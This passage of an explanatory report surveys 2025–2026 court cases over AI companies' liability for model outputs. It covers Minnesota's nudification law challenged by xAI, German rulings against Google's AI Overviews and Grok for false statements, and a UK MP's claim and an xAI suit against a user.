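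Minnesota went further with a law that penalises companies whose AI makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The penalty can reach $500,000, as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, and on 2 October 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

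German courts have been more willing to treat AI output as the company's own statement. In May 2026, a Munich court granted an injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) explains that the court saw the overview as a new text with claims that none of the cited pages contained. The court rejected the defence that users could check the sources, though The Decoder (2026) reports that Google repeated it afterwards.

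A Hamburg court had already ordered xAI in September 2025 to stop Grok from falsely claiming that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. A court in Hamm ruled against a company whose chatbot had given false information about doctors' specialist titles. The company had denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements, according to the law firm CMS. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may review that decision. All three rulings concern false statements of fact, so they don't establish how a German court would treat an insult copied accurately from a forum.

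In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim that tests whether xAI is liable for sexualised images that Grok's users generate (Stanciuc, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, 2026). In July 2026, xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). Even if xAI wins that case, the user's liability would not by itself clear the company, since a court could find both at fault.
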